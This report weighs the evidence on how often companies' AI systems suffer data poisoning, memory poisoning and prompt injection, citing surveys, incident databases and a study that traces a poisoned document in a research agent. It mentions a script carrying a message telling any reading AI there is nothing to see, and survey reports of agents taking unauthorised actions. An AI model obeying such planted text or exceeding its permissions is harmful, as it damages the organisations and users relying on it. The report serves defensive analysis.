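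Loose definitions can inflate the count of poisoning attacks. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told CSO that the company had caught data poisoning in real attacks. His example was a malicious script that included a message to any AI reading it that there was nothing to see. That is prompt injection rather than data poisoning, because the message doesn't corrupt any stored data.

| Event | Evidence on record | Losses |
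|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data or documents | Two unverified accounts in a 2022 survey | None measured |
| Poisoned assistant memory | 50 prompts from 31 companies (Microsoft) | None shown |
| Prompt injection | Some of the roughly 126 companies with an attack on AI (IBM) | $5.89 million on average, from an unstated number of cases |
| Compromised packages and vendors | LiteLLM, postmark-mcp and Drift | Confirmed theft of keys or data; total cost unknown |
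| Stolen credentials | The way in for 13% of breaches (jcmunera) | Large, mostly without any AI system |
| Unapproved use of AI | Third most common non-malicious insider action (Verizon) | Company data leaves; cost seldom known |

### What incident databases can and can't count

Public databases of AI incidents do little to fill the gaps. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the AI Incident Database held 1,366 separate incidents in March 2026. It covers harms of every kind, so the total is a poor measure of attacks on companies.

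*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026), by two leaders of the OWASP list, compares the two parts of the list's 2026 ranking, the practitioners' vote and the incident records. More than a third of the records, such as those of facial recognition errors and biased hiring tools, did not involve an LLM weakness. Most of the rest were software advisories, which describe flaws that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone did.

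Prompt injection, the practitioners' first choice, ranked 12th in the incident records, with a plausible range from 4th to 18th. Lambros and Wilson could not estimate how many real poisoning cases their method missed, so they ranked poisoning by the vote alone. About 29 people voted. The low incident ranks and the high expert ranks are therefore both weak evidence of how common these attacks are.

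Errors also arise when databases copy from each other. The AI-written summary in the OECD AI incident monitor's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) attributes the memory attacks to over 50 companies, but Microsoft had found 50 prompts and 31 companies.

### Why an attack might never reach the records

Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, examine a case of a poisoned document in GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent that writes research summaries. A user reports that one summary is wrong. An analyst can rule out a manipulated web page and a simple model error using the agent's log, which lists its plan, the web pages it visited and its calls to the model. The knowledge base is the remaining possible source of the error, but the log doesn't record which part of the program loaded which document.

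The analyst then turns to the source code, which contains 1,895 calls that could have let in outside content. The analyst can use the log to rule out only 377 of them and has to read the other 1,518, which would take hours. If the program had logged the name of each file it loaded, the analyst could have gone straight to the poisoned one.

Cai and colleagues built a tool that found the entry point in all eight incidents they tested. The tool needs the application's source code, which a company that buys a finished product doesn't have. It also doesn't cover the agents with the most freedom to do harm, those in which the model chooses the next step.

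In the example, somebody noticed the wrong answer and suspected an attack, but companies usually have an innocent explanation available. Lee argues that most companies already feed their AI systems stale manuals, old drafts and conflicting databases. Gary McGraw of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning calls this pollution and says that only intent separates it from poisoning. An employee at the insurer who found a page with the wrong flood excess would probably assume it was out of date and delete it without anyone asking who wrote it.

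Companies that do find an attack may keep quiet. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searches public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies for any acknowledgement of an AI risk, and estimates that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledge none. A company can manage a risk without mentioning it, and these documents concern risks, not incidents. Still, a company that doesn't mention a risk seems unlikely to volunteer that a related incident has happened. Data-protection law requires companies to report leaks of personal data, but a planted page that makes a model give wrong answers may not leak any.

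If companies detect and publish a fraction d of poisoning attacks, the chance that N attacks all stay hidden is (1 − d)^N. If d is 1%, 300 attacks have about a 5% chance of all staying hidden (0.99^300), so an empty public record is compatible with a few hundred attacks but hardly with several thousand. If d is 0.1%, about 3,000 attacks have the same 5% chance. Nobody knows d, though a company could estimate its own by planting harmless false pages and counting how many its staff report.

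### Confidence, controls and outcomes

AvePoint's survey covered 750 leaders responsible for information management, data security or AI (method described in Osterman Research, *The State of AI 2026*, 2026). More than 80% were very or extremely confident that they could prevent unauthorised access to data through AI, but 72% of the "very confident" and 62% of the "extremely confident" had suffered such an incident in the previous 12 months.

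These results show that confidence does not guarantee safety, but it is somewhat informative, since the most confident group had fewer incidents. The published figures omit the incident rate among respondents with little confidence. If that rate were 90%, confidence would be fairly informative. Some respondents may also have become confident because they had fixed the cause of an earlier incident.

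The survey also defines a breach broadly. It reports that 89.5% of organisations had a breach related to generative AI, but it counts inaccurate content and insecure code from a coding assistant as breaches. It reports that malicious or untrusted inputs had manipulated agents at 49.6% of organisations, which is hard to reconcile with IBM's study, where only 21% of companies that had definitely suffered a breach reported any attack on AI.

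FusionAuth, which sells login software, found the opposite pattern. In *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach*, the organisations that felt most prepared were hit hardest, and 65% of all respondents reported a confirmed incident involving AI and identity. Companies with many agents may prepare more but also have more to attack, and they may be better at spotting incidents.

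Whether controls themselves reduce attacks is a better question than whether confidence does. IBM found that 92% of companies with an attack on AI lacked proper access controls for it, while Cybersecurity Dive reports that only four in ten of the organisations limited access to their AI systems. If both answers describe the same control, the study's 602 companies divide roughly like this:

| | Companies | Had an attack on AI | Rate |
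|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access to AI systems | 241 | 10 | 4% |
| Did not | 361 | 116 | 32% |

An eightfold difference would be strong evidence that the lag causes harm. But hindsight probably exaggerates the difference, because a company that has just been attacked will tend to decide its controls were not "proper". The companies without limits may also have used more AI.

The risk consultancy Kroll (2026) found a smaller difference in the same direction. Over two years, 89% of organisations with very low security maturity had an incident involving AI, compared with 54% of those with very high maturity. Mature companies should notice more of their incidents, so better detection can't explain why they reported fewer, but company size or the way respondents judged maturity might.

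Kroll also reports that AI-related incidents cost 27% of organisations more than $1 million. Together, these studies make it likely that weak controls cause some losses. They mostly measure general security, though, and can't show how much a company would save by adding a defence against poisoning or injection.

### Basic security first, or agents first

Verizon's Daniel Lawson argues that "foundational principles of security and strong risk management remain the most effective defense". Chris Shaw of AvePoint similarly blames basic data protection and governance failings that AI has exposed (Mitchell, 2026, *Most firms hit by AI security incidents, study finds*). The breach studies are the best evidence for this position. Attackers mostly get in through unpatched software, stolen credentials and vendors, and even the attacks on AI in IBM's study usually came through a plug-in or a misconfigured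 cloud service.

Verizon's report also draws on Anthropic's data about 793 people or groups that misused Claude for attacks. Jcmunera reports that the typical technique these attackers asked Claude about already appeared in 55 known pieces of malware, and concludes that companies should stop treating AI as a separate threat category. But this evidence is about criminals who use AI against ordinary systems, so it doesn't show how often criminals attack a company's AI. Verizon's breach data is also from 2025, before many companies had given agents access to email or payments.

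The opposing view is that records omit attacks that companies fail to recognise. The long search in Cai and colleagues' example and the lack of an estimate for poisoning in Lambros and Wilson's work both support this. Mistakes also do more harm when agents are involved. In AvePoint's survey, 34.1% of organisations reported that an agent had taken unauthorised actions, such as changing data or executing transactions. Check Point Research sees the length of malicious prompts as a sign that indirect injection is moving into practical use, although Check Point sells defences against it.

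Poor detection can't hide every kind of loss, however. If assistants hijacked by prompt injection were sending large sums to criminals, finance teams would notice the missing money even if they misunderstood the cause. Hidden harm is therefore more likely to be gradual, such as a purchasing assistant that keeps favouring one supplier. Kasabji, who takes memory poisoning seriously, says that mainly researchers, rather than criminals, are using it, which gives companies time to prepare.

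The two sides would agree on much of the insurer's budget, including software updates, strong logins and narrow permissions for the assistant's account. They would disagree about filters for planted passages, scanners for backdoors and monitors for an agent's tool calls. A company whose staff only use chatbots has little reason to buy these before it has caught up on updates. But the insurer's assistant reads strangers' emails and drafts payments, so an attacker can target it by email without an unpatched flaw or a stolen password. Faster updates would not reduce that risk, so the insurer has to limit what the assistant can do before launching it, even if other security work is unfinished.
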